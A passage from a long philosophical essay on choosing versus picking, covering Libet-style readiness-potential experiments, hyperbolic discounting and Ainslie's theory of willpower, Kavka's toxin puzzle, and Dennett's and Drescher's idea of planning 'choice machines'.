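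*Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) accepts that reasons do not settle hard cases and that picking arbitrarily still seems wrong. It argues that a person may have a reason to choose rather than pick, which may come from the choice itself and not from either option. A judge might have to decide which of two equally suitable parents a child should live with. Even if a coin toss would give as good a result, the judge may owe the family a decision based on reasons. This reason to choose doesn't favor either parent, but it explains why people keep thinking about such decisions, and perhaps why they feel guilty when they stop.

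Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser suggested briefly, near the end of their paper, that picking may underlie "the very core of our being what we are". Ullmann-Margalit later developed this idea for decisions that transform the person who makes them. A religious convert, for example, may end up with different values, and it isn't clear whether the old or the new values should justify the decision to convert. She also argued that all reasons belong to some framework, so no reason can justify the choice of the framework itself.

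Ben-Menahem accepts that people often make large decisions with little reasoning, but she denies that they must. A person's beliefs and values are not a deductive system with fixed axioms. People who gave up communism or life on a kibbutz usually disliked the results first and questioned the principles only later. Her account seems truer to how people change their minds. It also implies that people make fewer momentous decisions by mere picking than Ullmann-Margalit supposed, though probably still some.

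### Choosing without knowing what is best

Exact ties are rare except between identical products, and parity is controversial. Much more often, one option may well be better, but the person can't tell which in the time she has. Richard Holton thinks this is why people need to make choices at all. His paper *The Act of Choice* describes choice as an action that a person's prior beliefs and desires do not determine. Once the question of what to do has come up, she typically has to choose before she will act, and choosing is typically enough to get her to act.

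In the lecture notes *Free Will V*, Holton (2009) distinguishes deciding *that* an action is best, which produces a belief, from deciding *to* do it, which produces an intention. A person comparing six flats may never reach a belief about which is best, but she can still choose one. If such a belief always came first and always settled the intention, choice would serve no useful purpose and could only go wrong.

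Holton thinks this account is compatible with determinism, although it sounds libertarian. Even if beliefs and desires don't determine a choice, an unconscious disposition or some other process in the brain might determine it completely. He also avoids a regress of choosers by denying that every act needs a choice behind it. People usually make choices without first choosing to make them.

Holton argues that someone can choose a flat, rather than merely pick one, even if her beliefs and desires don't settle which she takes. We merely pick, he says, when we know that we are using a random process, or one that might as well be random. When we choose, we don't know this, and often the process is much better than random. He cites Gary Klein's research on fire-fighters, who often make good decisions without being able to explain how. He also cites a gambling game in which Antoine Bechara and colleagues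 reported that players began to favour the better decks of cards before they could say which were better. The gambling result is weaker evidence than it once seemed, because when Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players more carefully, most of those who played well knew a good deal about the decks.

Holton reads the stocking experiment in a similar way. He thinks people probably selected the right-most pair first and inferred from their selection that it must be the best. He suggests that in many ordinary cases judgment and choice develop together: an option appeals to someone, she imagines taking it, and this changes her opinion of it, which makes it more or less appealing.

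Selecting may feel much the same to the fire-fighter and the stocking shopper. Both select something without knowing what led them to it, and on Holton's account both choose. The fire-fighter's choice is better because training has made her sensitive to the fire, not because she chooses. The waiting device does not need choice in Holton's sense, because its rule ranks any two offers it can read. An engineer who wanted to improve it would give it something like the fire-fighter's training before giving it a way to act when its rankings fail.

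### What someone could do and what she would stand behind

The luck objection to libertarianism is also a worry about picking, since an undetermined action may look like a pick even when the person has excellent reasons for it. In *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, List and Rabinowicz (2014) answer by distinguishing the actions that are possible for her from those she endorses.

We can picture a person's life as a path that branches wherever more than one continuation is possible. She can do otherwise at a decision if, given her history up to that point, more than one course of action is possible. Her action is not merely a pick if, of those possible courses, she endorses only the one she takes.

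List and Rabinowicz give the example of Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his views at Worms in 1521 and allegedly said that he could do no other. They think that he could have renounced them, but not with endorsement, because refusing was the only course he endorsed. They don't think that this made him any less free.

Their model shows that one can consistently want both open alternatives and a special relation to the action one takes. They deliberately leave aside whether Luther's endorsement brought about his refusal. Van Inwagen could still ask why, if the scene were replayed a thousand times, Luther would sometimes recant.

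The model also has an odd consequence for ties. The soup shopper endorses taking either can, so she has what Luther lacked, the ability to do otherwise with endorsement. She is as free as she could be to take either one, but her reasons don't favor either can, and her endorsement can't explain why she takes the left one because it covers the right one equally well.

### Experiments on movements that nobody has a reason to time

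The best-known experiment on free will studied almost pure picking. Benjamin Libet and colleagues (1983) asked a handful of participants to flex a hand or finger whenever they felt like it, while they watched a spot moving round a clock face. Afterwards, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements.

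On average, participants placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. The readiness potential began roughly 350 milliseconds before the urge. Many people concluded that the brain decides first and the conscious person finds out later. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, however, Libet thought that voluntary processes begin unconsciously but that consciousness can still veto the movement.

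However, the participants had already agreed to move. *The performance of mind* argues that they had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the movement's exact timing came late. They also had no reason to prefer one moment to another, so they were picking a moment the way the shopper picks a can.

Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2012) proposed that the readiness potential is not the trace of an early decision at all. They modelled the activity that leads to a movement as a quantity x that changes over each small step of time Δt by

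Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

Here I is a weak, constant input, which we can think of as the participant's willingness to follow the instructions. The term kx is a leak that pulls the activity back as it grows, and cξ is random noise. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, below the threshold for moving. Noise makes x fluctuate around that level, and the person moves when x happens to cross the threshold.

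Such a process can produce a smooth build-up without any early decision. Experimenters line up dozens of recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. Every stretch they average therefore ends with the noise rising to the threshold, so the average looks like a ramp. In effect, the participant's brain breaks the tie between moments with something like a random number, while her earlier decision to cooperate keeps its activity close enough to the threshold for noise to push it over.

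To test the model, the researchers asked participants to press a button at will, but also to press it as fast as possible whenever they heard an unpredictable sound. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, the model predicted that the fastest responses would come when background activity already happened to be high, so a slow build-up should precede them even though participants could not have been preparing for the sound. The recordings showed this build-up.

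Noise may be only part of the explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), participants waited for a target and could skip ahead when they wished. In other blocks, they skipped only when told to. Brain activity became more similar across trials before self-initiated skips than before instructed ones, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The noise model could reproduce this result only with the added assumption that noise decreases before self-initiated actions. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, revised the model's noise so that its level at one moment resembled its level shortly before, as in real brains.

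*Probing for intentions* finds that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect people's awareness of preparing to move. It also describes the signal's role in starting an action as contested.

### When the decision matters

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested whether the readiness potential also precedes decisions that people have reasons to care about. About twenty participants saw pairs of charitable organisations and pressed a key to select one from each pair. In the deliberate condition, selecting an organisation could send it a real $1,000 donation. In the arbitrary condition, both organisations would get $500 whichever one the participant selected. The screens and key presses were much the same in both conditions.

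Participants' choices largely followed their earlier ratings of the organisations when the money depended on those choices, and were close to chance when it did not. The expected readiness potential appeared before arbitrary decisions but was absent before deliberate ones. The researchers explained this with a model in which random fluctuations drive arbitrary decisions and the values of the options drive deliberate ones.

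If this is right, we can't simply extend Libet's finding about finger movements to a decision about a job or a large donation. But the evidence comes from one fairly small experiment, and an absent signal is hard to interpret. Other unconscious activity, elsewhere in the brain, might still have settled which charity got the money before the participant was aware of deciding. Çagatay (2021), in *Knowing Your Choice Before You Choose*, argues that criticisms of Libet-style experiments do not fully remove the doubt those experiments cast on free will. He has a point, because showing that a signal doesn't reveal an early unconscious decision doesn't show that there was a conscious one. The donation experiment also measured decisions that took seconds, whereas someone might spend weeks choosing a career.

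It does suggest that the choices most like a bare picker's require the least from the person. When each charity received 500 dollars regardless of her choice, a participant could have flipped a coin and lost nothing. When her choice mattered, what she knew and cared about largely determined it, leaving little for a picker to do. Descartes, whom Champagne quotes as an opponent, called the indifference we feel when no reason pushes us either way "the lowest grade of freedom".

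The woman with the 100-dollar offer thinks the larger sum is worth the wait, and she would be annoyed with herself if she took the 50 dollars. Because she is not indifferent, a tie-breaker would not help her. Her difficulty, if she has one, will be keeping to her judgment when the smaller sum is in front of her.

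## Choosing between a sooner and a later reward

People often fail to keep to a judgment like hers. Someone can plan all week to save their pay and then spend it on Friday, even though they have learned nothing new about saving. Many researchers explain this by how people discount, which means valuing a reward less because it will come later. They disagree about the formula for discounting, and the standard one in economics cannot account for temptation.

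### Two formulas for delay

The standard formula is exponential. If A is the value a reward would have immediately, D is the delay and d is a number between 0 and 1, the present value V is

V = A × d^D.

With d = 0.9 and delays in days, each further day of waiting removes a tenth of whatever value is left. The rival formula is hyperbolic, and the psychologist James Mazur gave it its most common form in 1987:

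V = A / (1 + kD).

Here k measures impatience. With k = 0.5 a day, a reward loses a third of its value over the first day of delay, but only about 8 percent between the tenth and eleventh days.

Suppose the woman hears about her offer a week early. She can have 50 dollars next Monday or 100 dollars that Thursday. The table shows how much each sum is worth to her as Monday approaches, with k = 0.5 and d = 0.9.

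| Days until the 50 dollars | 50, hyperbolic | 100, hyperbolic | 50, exponential | 100, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 23.9 | 34.9 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 36.5 | 53.1 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 45.0 | 65.6 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 72.9 |

If she discounts hyperbolically, she prefers the 100 dollars until the day before the 50 is due. On that day the two are worth the same to her, and from then on she prefers the 50. If she discounts exponentially, the 100 is worth about 46 percent more to her than the 50 however far away they are, so her preference never changes.

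An exponential discounter can still be very impatient. With d = 0.75, a three-day delay reduces the present value of the 100 dollars to 42.2 dollars, so she takes the 50. But she would have planned to take the 50 all along, so she would not be abandoning an earlier plan to wait.

Ainslie compares hyperbolic discounting to walking towards a short building with a taller one behind it. From far away the taller building looks taller, but close up the short one does. He argues that we correct for this distortion without thinking when we look at buildings, but can't reason it away when we look at rewards.

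He has tried such choices on many audiences. When he offers a cheque for 100 dollars now or one for 200 dollars in three years, more than half of the audience usually takes the 100. When he delays both cheques by six years, virtually everyone takes the 200. Those choices were hypothetical, but Ainslie and Monterosso report a similar result from a laboratory study in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*. In that 1995 experiment by Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein, more than 90 percent of participants switched from a smaller, earlier cash award to a larger, later one as the delays to both grew.

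### Committing oneself in advance

Someone who knows that her preference will change can act before it does. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. For the same reason, people buy tempting food in small packages although large ones are cheaper, and students set themselves early deadlines for term papers. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives the example of a student who goes to the library so that friends and television will be out of reach.

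Pigeons can also rule out a smaller, sooner reward in advance. In *Commitment, choice and self-control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) offered pigeons two seconds of access to grain immediately or four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The birds always took the smaller meal. The experimenters then let them choose earlier, between two routes. After a delay, the first route led to the same choice as before, while the second led only to the larger meal. When the delay was short, the pigeons took the first route and then ate the smaller meal, but when it was long, they took the second.

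*Impulse control in pigeons* (Ainslie, 1974) describes a later experiment in which ten pigeons got a small, immediate meal for pecking a key and a larger, delayed meal for leaving it alone. Most pecked on more than 95 percent of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour, which lit up earlier. Pecking it stopped the tempting option from appearing. Three of the ten birds consistently pecked this key, but they left it alone when it had no effect on what came later, so they weren't just fond of the colour.

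The behavior of these three birds can be explained without assuming that they know their own weakness. Over many trials, a pigeon can learn that the large meal follows if it pecks the early key and the small meal follows if it doesn't. Both meals are still some time away when the early key lights up, so a bird that discounts hyperbolically prefers the large one. The bird only has to learn what usually happens next, which includes its later lapse, and it can do this without recognizing the lapse as its own.

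Commitment is less reliable when the tempting option is penalized rather than removed. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose a route on which they would be punished for taking the smaller reward. They chose this route more often in some conditions than in others, and after choosing it they occasionally took the smaller reward anyway and were punished.

In the two studies in *Restricting Temptations*, the same participants chose the later reward more often when they could rule out the sooner one in advance than when they had to resist it by willpower. The more impulsive participants benefited most from this precommitment.

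Patience by itself is poor evidence of reflection. In experiments, rats, lemurs, monkeys, apes and several species of bird have passed up a small reward now for a larger one later, which human children don't reliably do until they are about four. In *Self-control in pigeons under the Mischel paradigm*, Grosch and Neuringer (1981) gave pigeons a version of the psychologist Walter Mischel's test of whether preschool children can wait for a better treat. *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on the domestic chicken, suggests that self-control may go along with planning and self-awareness, but it says the connection with planning still needs to be clarified.

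### Deciding for a whole series

Often nobody can put the temptation out of reach. The hyperbolic formula implies that an agent can also become patient by making many similar choices together, which Ainslie calls bundling.

Suppose the woman gets the same offer every Monday for five weeks. On the first Monday, with 50 dollars in front of her, she has to settle all five at once. She can have the 50 every time or wait for the 100 every time. With k = 0.5, the sooner rewards are worth

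50 + 11.11 + 6.25 + 4.35 + 3.33 = 75.04,

and the later ones are worth

40 + 16.67 + 10.53 + 7.69 + 6.06 = 80.95.

She chooses the 100s, even though the first 50 dollars is as tempting as ever. She would prefer the sooner reward only in the first pair, because in the other four both sums are far enough away for her to prefer the 100. If she had to decide for only three weeks together, the totals would be 67.4 for the 50s and 67.2 for the 100s, and she would just barely take the 50s.

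Bundling makes no difference to an exponential discounter. With d = 0.75, each later reward of 100 dollars is worth 84 percent of the sooner 50 dollars it competes with, and this ratio stays the same however many such pairs she adds together.

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) tested bundling on students. They first used an auction to find the smallest immediate sum each student preferred to a larger, later one. Some students then made five separate choices between such sums, a week apart. Others made a single choice at the start that settled all five weeks, and they took the larger sums substantially more often. Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern with slices of pizza instead of money.

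A student who has to choose for five weeks may just feel she ought to look sensible. To rule this out, Ainslie and Monterosso ran a similar experiment on eight rats in 2003. They measured how much immediate sugar water a rat valued as much as a fixed amount three seconds later. In one condition the rats chose on every trial, and in the other each choice set the reward for three consecutive trials. The delay reduced the reward's value less for all eight rats when each choice covered three trials.

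The rats' extra patience came from how the experimenters grouped the rewards, presumably not from any principle, and the same may be true of much of the students' patience. A creature can therefore become more patient without reflecting on anything. But a person on a diet has no experimenter to group her meals. If reflection plays a part in self-control, it is probably in doing the grouping oneself.

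### Disputes about the curve

Most behavioural economists prefer a different formula, which David Laibson introduced in the 1990s. It leaves an immediate reward at full value and multiplies the value of every delayed reward by an extra fraction β, so a delayed reward is worth V = A × β × d^D. This quasi-hyperbolic formula is easier to use in economic models, and it also produces reversals. With β = 0.5 and d = 0.98, the woman values the 50 at 21.7 and the 100 at 40.9 a week ahead. When the 50 is in front of her, she values it at 50 and the 100 at 47.1.

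With those figures, it also predicts bundling, because the sooner rewards total about 121 over the five weeks and the later ones about 181. The students' results therefore cannot show that the pure hyperbola is correct.

In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012), Ainslie accepts that the rival formula can produce this effect, but only for someone whose long-term discounting is already gentle. He takes four rewards of 10 units, spaced 10 time units apart, and discounts them so steeply that the first is worth 1 unit from 10 time units away. Together, the four are worth 1.11 units with exponential discounting and 2.15 with hyperbolic discounting, because a hyperbolic curve flattens out at long delays. He thinks people are born discounting steeply and have to learn to discount gently, so a theory of self-control has to explain gentle discounting.

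He also cites reversals in which neither reward is immediate. People who would rather have $50 after one year than $100 after three often stopped favouring the smaller sum when both payments lay three years further off. Laibson's original formula cannot explain this, because β reduces all four sums alike.

George Loewenstein proposed that aroused appetite or emotion makes imminent rewards more tempting. This is plausible for a hungry person who smells bread, but less so for someone who puts off her tax return. An early brain-imaging study seemed to show that some reward areas respond only to imminent rewards, but later work found that all the brain's valuation areas also respond to delayed ones.

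*Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) argues that precommitment is best explained by several decision systems with different discount rates. This may be compatible with a hyperbolic discount curve, since an average of many exponential curves can come close to one. The two sides would then disagree more about what in the brain produces the curve than about its shape.

There is strong evidence that preferences reverse with time, but weaker evidence that discounting follows one exact curve. In *Effects of intertrial reinforcers on self-control choice*, Mazur (1994) reported results "generally consistent" with hyperbolic decline. But people who plan their finances often seem to discount exponentially, as Ainslie and Monterosso acknowledge. Ainslie attributes this to learned rules, which fits his theory but also makes it harder to refute.

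### How a forecast becomes a motive

In ordinary life, the woman doesn't have to decide for all five Mondays at once. When she can take the first 50 dollars, her favorite plan is to take it and wait for the 100 dollars in each of the other four weeks. She values that plan at 90.95, compared with 80.95 for waiting every time. But next Monday she can take another 50 dollars, and the same plan will appeal to her again.

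Ainslie's theory of the will is an answer to this problem. The woman knows from experience that her preferences shift, so she can't simply trust her plans. Her best evidence of what she will do next Monday is what she does today, in much the same situation. If she takes the 50 dollars, she has less reason to expect that she will ever get the later hundreds than if she waits.

Those future hundreds have some value to her now, even after discounting. Her choice today therefore changes the value of everything she expects to follow, which may be enough to make her wait. If she does, by next Monday she has waited successfully once, which makes it easier to believe that she will wait again and gives her more to lose by giving in. Ainslie calls this recursive self-prediction, because her choice and her forecast affect each other.

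A rough calculation shows how much the forecast has to change. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to wait in each of the four later weeks. Waiting in all four is worth 15.9 more to her today than giving in every time, but waiting today is worth 10 less than giving in. So waiting today is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of waiting in each later week by at least 63 percentage points, for instance from 20 percent to 85. With ten weeks instead of five, about 40 points would be enough.

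Ainslie describes the woman's successive selves as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if they cooperate. He has demonstrated the game to lecture audiences by going along the rows and asking each person to say "cooperate", which earns everyone in the room a dime, or "defect", which earns that person alone a dollar. Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so it pays only if it leads at least ten later players to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. Nobody can punish an earlier player, just as the woman cannot punish her past self. But if someone defects, later players may conclude that cooperation has ended and defect too.

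The game is only an illustration of how a group can hold to a policy without anyone in charge, and Ainslie reports that players' choices depended heavily on how they wanted to look to the others. He thinks a person's will works the same way. He calls this "a will without an organ", meaning that resolve comes from bargaining among ordinary motives over time and needs no separate faculty to overrule them.

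Much of the bargaining concerns what counts as a lapse. A personal rule, such as "no drinking", defines which choices a person treats as tests of her resolve. A recovering alcoholic may reason that a drink on New Year's Eve would not be a sign that she will drink during the rest of the year, and she may be right. But the same reasoning could then excuse a drink on her birthday, and later on Saturdays. A rule is easier to keep when it has an obvious boundary, and Ainslie suggests that this is why people give up smoking or drinking more often than they keep weight off. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody can give up eating altogether, and hunger differs from a craving for nicotine in other ways.

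Not everyone agrees that motives alone can explain a choice. *The Addict in Us all* adds a separate stage of choosing, after a person judges what is best and before they act on that judgment. It cites an experiment in which choosing took more self-control than judging did. Such experiments usually measure how much self-control people have left afterwards, but large replication attempts have found little sign of the effect they rely on.

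### Evidence that people read their choices this way

Kirby and Guastello told a third group of students, who chose freely each week, that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. These students were more patient than those who were told nothing, but less patient than those who chose for all five weeks at once. Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues made a similar suggestion to smokers and non-smokers. The smokers, who began less patient than the non-smokers, became more patient, but the non-smokers did not change. Ainslie thinks the non-smokers may already have been treating each choice as a test of how they would choose later. In both studies, the experimenters may simply have hinted at the right answer.

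Ainslie's *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* (2013) describes experiments in which alcoholic volunteers drank either alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo. Those who believed they had drunk alcohol felt craving, whether or not they had. This fits the idea that a lapse harms a person by changing what she expects of herself, though expecting alcohol could cause craving in other ways.

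Ainslie got a less helpful answer when he questioned people most directly. He asked people trying to break a bad habit whether giving in today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, and they were almost as likely to say no as yes. He concludes that people notice very little about how their own willpower works. A sceptic could just as reasonably conclude that many people don't use their choices as forecasts.

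Ainslie (2007), in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, relies partly on imagined cases because experiments in this area are so hard to do. In one, which he credits to John Monterosso, an angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She then seems to have no reason to refuse a cigarette today. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, she has no reason to refuse it either. Ainslie concludes that refusing matters only because it sets a precedent.

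This goes a little too far, because a cigarette today might also strengthen tomorrow's craving through its effect on her body, and the angel's guarantee would remove that reason along with the other. The case makes it very plausible that she refuses for the sake of her future choices, but it doesn't show how today's cigarette affects them.

### Kavka's toxin puzzle

In 1983, Gregory Kavka published a case in which a billionaire offers a woman a large sum if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, she will get the money before the time comes to drink and can keep it even if she doesn't drink.

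Once she has the money, she seems to have no reason to drink. But she can foresee this, and it is hard to sincerely intend to do something one expects to have no reason to do. So she may be unable to form the intention, however much she wants the money. Kavka concluded that we can't intend things at will, because our intentions depend on our reasons for the action itself.

Ainslie replaces the scanner with a film role. A mediocre actor has to play a man terrified of a toboggan run, and he can't fake the fear. He really is afraid of the run, so he could play the scene well if he had signed up to go down it himself. The director is happy to use a stunt man, so the actor could back out after the scene, but if he knows he can, he won't be frightened enough to play it well.

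In Ainslie's view, the actor has to stake something on going down the run, and all he has to stake is his own credibility. If he backs out, he will find it harder to believe himself the next time he resolves to face something frightening. The more he cares about that, the more reason he has to go down the run, and the more sincerely he can intend to. Kavka had ruled out side bets with other people, but this is a bet the actor makes with himself.

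The solution works only if he sees the toboggan run as a test of his resolve in general. He could reasonably treat it as a freak event that won't recur, and Ainslie accepts that a future self might exclude it when judging how far to trust his intentions. Kavka's puzzle is as hard as before for someone with no future resolutions to protect.

A fixed rule-follower has no such difficulty. If an engineer gave a machine the rule "drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon", a scan of its program at midnight would show everything that determines whether it will drink. The machine would win the money and then drink, because it would have no way to reconsider.

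### Evidence and influence

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of intention and planning, raised an objection to Ainslie's theory that Scott-Kakures, in a review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, presents as still pressing. If the woman waits today, this may be good evidence that she will wait next week, but producing evidence that something will happen doesn't make it happen. Dry pavement is evidence that it hasn't rained, but drying the pavement doesn't prevent rain. If she looks back next Monday and thinks "I waited last time, so I expect I will wait now", she is predicting her behaviour as an observer might and hasn't yet found a reason to wait.

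Ainslie's reply draws on Newcomb's problem, in which a being that predicts people's choices very reliably has set out two boxes. The first contains 1,000 dollars. The second contains a million if the being predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always yields 1,000 dollars more than taking only the second, but many people feel strongly that they should take just the second. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) called this magical thinking, because these people treat their choice as if it could cause the million to be there, when it is only a sign that it is.

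Ainslie thinks people are drawn to taking one box in Newcomb's problem because they know a similar situation from real life. When someone faces a familiar temptation, she is the predictor, and the million is her present expectation of all the rewards of self-control. If she gives in, she stops expecting those rewards and loses much of her motive for resisting next time. Her choice is evidence about her future behaviour, and it also affects that behaviour because she sees the evidence herself.

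This answers the charge that today's choice has no influence on next week's. She will remember today's choice, the memory will change next week's forecast, and the forecast will change what next week's options are worth to her. It is less clear that she would be right to let the memory count. Next Monday she could point out that last week is over and that the later hundreds are still as available as ever.

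If she expects every lapse to ruin her confidence, and it does, then waiting is the best choice each week. If she treats lapses as unimportant, a single one does little harm, and she has little reason to resist it. Each attitude tends to confirm itself, and she can't decide which to adopt through accurate forecasting alone. Scott-Kakures asks whether bargaining between successive selves can by itself give her a rational basis for expecting to abstain, and thinks Ainslie's book may contain an answer. Bratman relies more on plans and policies that a person adopts and then treats as settled.

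### What the waiting device lacks

The waiting device also changes its selection as time passes, but in the opposite direction. It selects 50 dollars in seven days over 100 dollars in ten, because the 100 is beyond its seven-day limit. If someone repeats the offer when the 50 is four or fewer days away, the 100 is within the limit, so the device selects it. The 50 does not become more attractive to the device as it gets closer, so the device has no temptation to manage.

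The device also does not predict its own selections, because its past selections are not inputs to its rule. Even if Monterosso's angel told it every selection it would make for the next ten years, its next selection would not change. The woman who waits because she wants to remain someone who waits has a motive the device could not have, even though both end up with 100 dollars.

An engineer could add some of what the device lacks. If she replaced its rule with the hyperbolic formula and set k at 0.5, it would favour the 100 dollars a week ahead but take the 50 when it arrived. If she also gave it a switch that locked out the 50 in advance and a way to learn what the switch did, it could learn to block the smaller reward, as three of Ainslie's pigeons did. She could then have it record its selections, make a forecast from that record, and count the forecast towards the value of each option.

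That machine would have every part of the mechanism Ainslie describes, so he would have little reason to deny that it has a will. Many people would still hesitate to say it has one, because the machine might take the 50 dollars and lower its forecast, but it would not be annoyed with itself, as the woman would.

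## Rules, planning and the ability to consider alternatives

The machine that values each option partly by its own forecast works out what would happen if it took the 50 dollars or if it waited before it selects either. The waiting device never does this. Gary Drescher, a computer scientist who also writes on philosophy, thinks this step separates choosing from merely reacting.

### Two kinds of machine

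In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a Reason interview about free will and evolution, the philosopher Daniel Dennett explains a distinction he borrowed from Drescher between situation-action machines and choice machines. A situation-action machine runs on rules of the form "in situation X, do A". Dennett compares it to someone who keeps a list in his wallet and checks it whenever he faces an important decision. If his circumstances match a line on the list, he does what the line says without knowing why. A choice machine predicts what would happen if it took different actions, then chooses according to how much it values those outcomes.

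The waiting device is a situation-action machine with a very short list. A choice machine, or planner, goes through more steps:

1. It lists the acts it could perform.
2. For each act, it uses a model of the world to predict the possible outcomes and how probable each would be.
3. It multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results.
4. It performs the act with the highest total.

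In symbols, the value of an act a is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the planner performs a, and U(o) is how much the planner values that outcome. Drescher describes the simple case in which each act has one outcome, and weighting by probability is the standard way to extend it.

In his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), Drescher imagines a virtual world that runs on a deterministic program. An agent in it predicts that stepping right would get it some fruit and stepping left would take it over a cliff, so it steps right. Drescher thinks the agent has made a choice, because choosing is this kind of computation. Saying that it didn't really choose, since the result was inevitable, is like saying that a computer didn't really add up a column of numbers. Tom Clark's review of Drescher's book *Good and Real* quotes a similar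 comparison with a motor, which really exerts force even if it was always going to.

These comparisons establish that the process takes place, but not that it is all there is to choosing. A libertarian can agree about motors and still hold that choices are different.

The last step in the list only returns the largest number, much as the circuit in the waiting device does, though it may look like a picker. Dennett argues that we can keep splitting an inner chooser into simpler parts until each has a job that a neuron could do. "Homunculi are fine as long as they're stupid," he says in the *Reason* interview. A planner's intelligence lies in the steps before the last one, so it can choose better than the waiting device without a better selector.

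### When the payer may go bankrupt

Suppose the woman learns that the payer has only a 30 percent chance of still being solvent in three days. Assume for simplicity that a dollar is worth the same to her whenever it comes. A planner in her position values waiting at 0.3 × $100 = $30 and taking the money now at $50, so it takes the $50. The waiting device still waits, because its rule does not depend on solvency.

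The engineer can patch this by adding an input for the chance of solvency and having the device multiply the later sum by it before comparing. The result is 30, less than the 75 that the rule requires, so the device now takes the 50 as well.

The following week the payer is solvent but will hand over the 100 dollars only in person, in a town that is a 60-dollar round trip away. The planner subtracts the fare, gets 40, and takes the 50 now, while the patched device waits for the 100. The engineer adds a line about fares. Then the woman receives a 50-dollar bill due tonight, with a 70-dollar penalty for paying late. If she takes the 50 now, she can pay the bill and end the week level. The device, now patched twice, still waits, although waiting means she gets 100 dollars, owes 120 and ends the week 20 dollars down.

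Each patch corrects a mistake that somebody has already noticed. Twenty true-or-false facts make 1,048,576 possible situations, and the engineer can't always cover them with one line per fact, because the facts interact. For instance, the train fare makes no difference if the payer has no money.

A planner also needs the relevant facts, and one whose model left out train fares would make the same mistake as the device. But once a planner has the fare in its model, nobody needs to add an instruction for using it. The planner can also use the fare in other decisions, such as whether to visit a friend in that town.

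Patching the comparison can't give the device a new option either, because its rule has only two possible results. The woman has a third option, which is to borrow 50 dollars from a friend tonight, wait for the 100, and repay her friend on Thursday. A planner that can combine simple acts could find this plan even if its designer had never thought of it.

Planning takes time and helps only where the world is regular enough to predict. Dennett imagines having to run across a field in a thunderstorm. He could time his run to avoid the lightning if it followed a pattern he could discover, but not if it struck at random. He concludes that determinism would give people more freedom, because it would make their predictions more reliable. But planning requires only reliable patterns, which an undetermined world might also have. In a world that hardly changes, a good fixed rule gives the same results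 as planning, and sooner.

### What "could" means in a search

A planner has to treat several acts as possible even though it will perform only one. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, attributes our sense that we could do otherwise to this. He starts from one of the simplest planning methods in artificial intelligence. The program marks its present state as reachable, then marks every state that one act would lead to from there, and repeats this from each newly marked state until it has marked the goal. Someone in San Jose who knows how to drive to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, can mark Berkeley as reachable without leaving home.

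Yudkowsky suggests that this mark feels, from the inside, like "I could go there". Acts get the mark first, because otherwise the search would have nothing to start from. People can also rule out whole groups of states at once. For example, if every domino must cover one square of each colour, dominoes can't fully cover a two-coloured board that has more squares of one colour than the other, so nobody needs to try the different arrangements.

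On this account, "I could jump off that cliff" means roughly that the speaker would jump if she wanted to. It can be true even if nothing will ever make her want to. It differs from "I could have a heart attack at any time", which means that a heart attack has some chance of happening.

Yudkowsky adds that nobody can write a decision algorithm that directly outputs the only act it can possibly output. This is true of a search, but not of every system that selects. The waiting device applies its rule to an offer and gets an answer without first supposing that it does something else, whereas the planner needs the alternatives to reach its answer.

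An incompatibilist will say that Yudkowsky has explained why the woman feels she has alternatives but hasn't shown that she has any. She wanted to know whether she could have taken the 50 dollars given the same past and laws of nature, but the mark indicates only what would have happened if she had wanted something else. Danielle could also have picked up the blond puppy in that conditional sense.

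One commenter on the post compared a person deliberating to a child who thinks he is controlling a video game that is playing itself. Another replied that the child's efforts have no effect on the game, whereas what goes on in a person's brain nearly always causes what she does. This reply refutes the comparison, since the woman would have acted differently if she hadn't thought about the payer's finances. But it doesn't meet the incompatibilist's demand, because a process can affect what happens and still have only one possible result.

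But the marks can be wrong, so they are more than feelings. Locke described a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with someone he longs to talk to. He wakes and gladly stays. If he thinks about leaving, he will wrongly mark the corridor as reachable. The woman is right to mark the 50 dollars as reachable, because the payer would hand it over if she asked. So even if determinism is true, there are facts about her options that she can use to decide. Planning needs no more than this, so anyone who thinks freedom does will need an argument that doesn't rest on planning.

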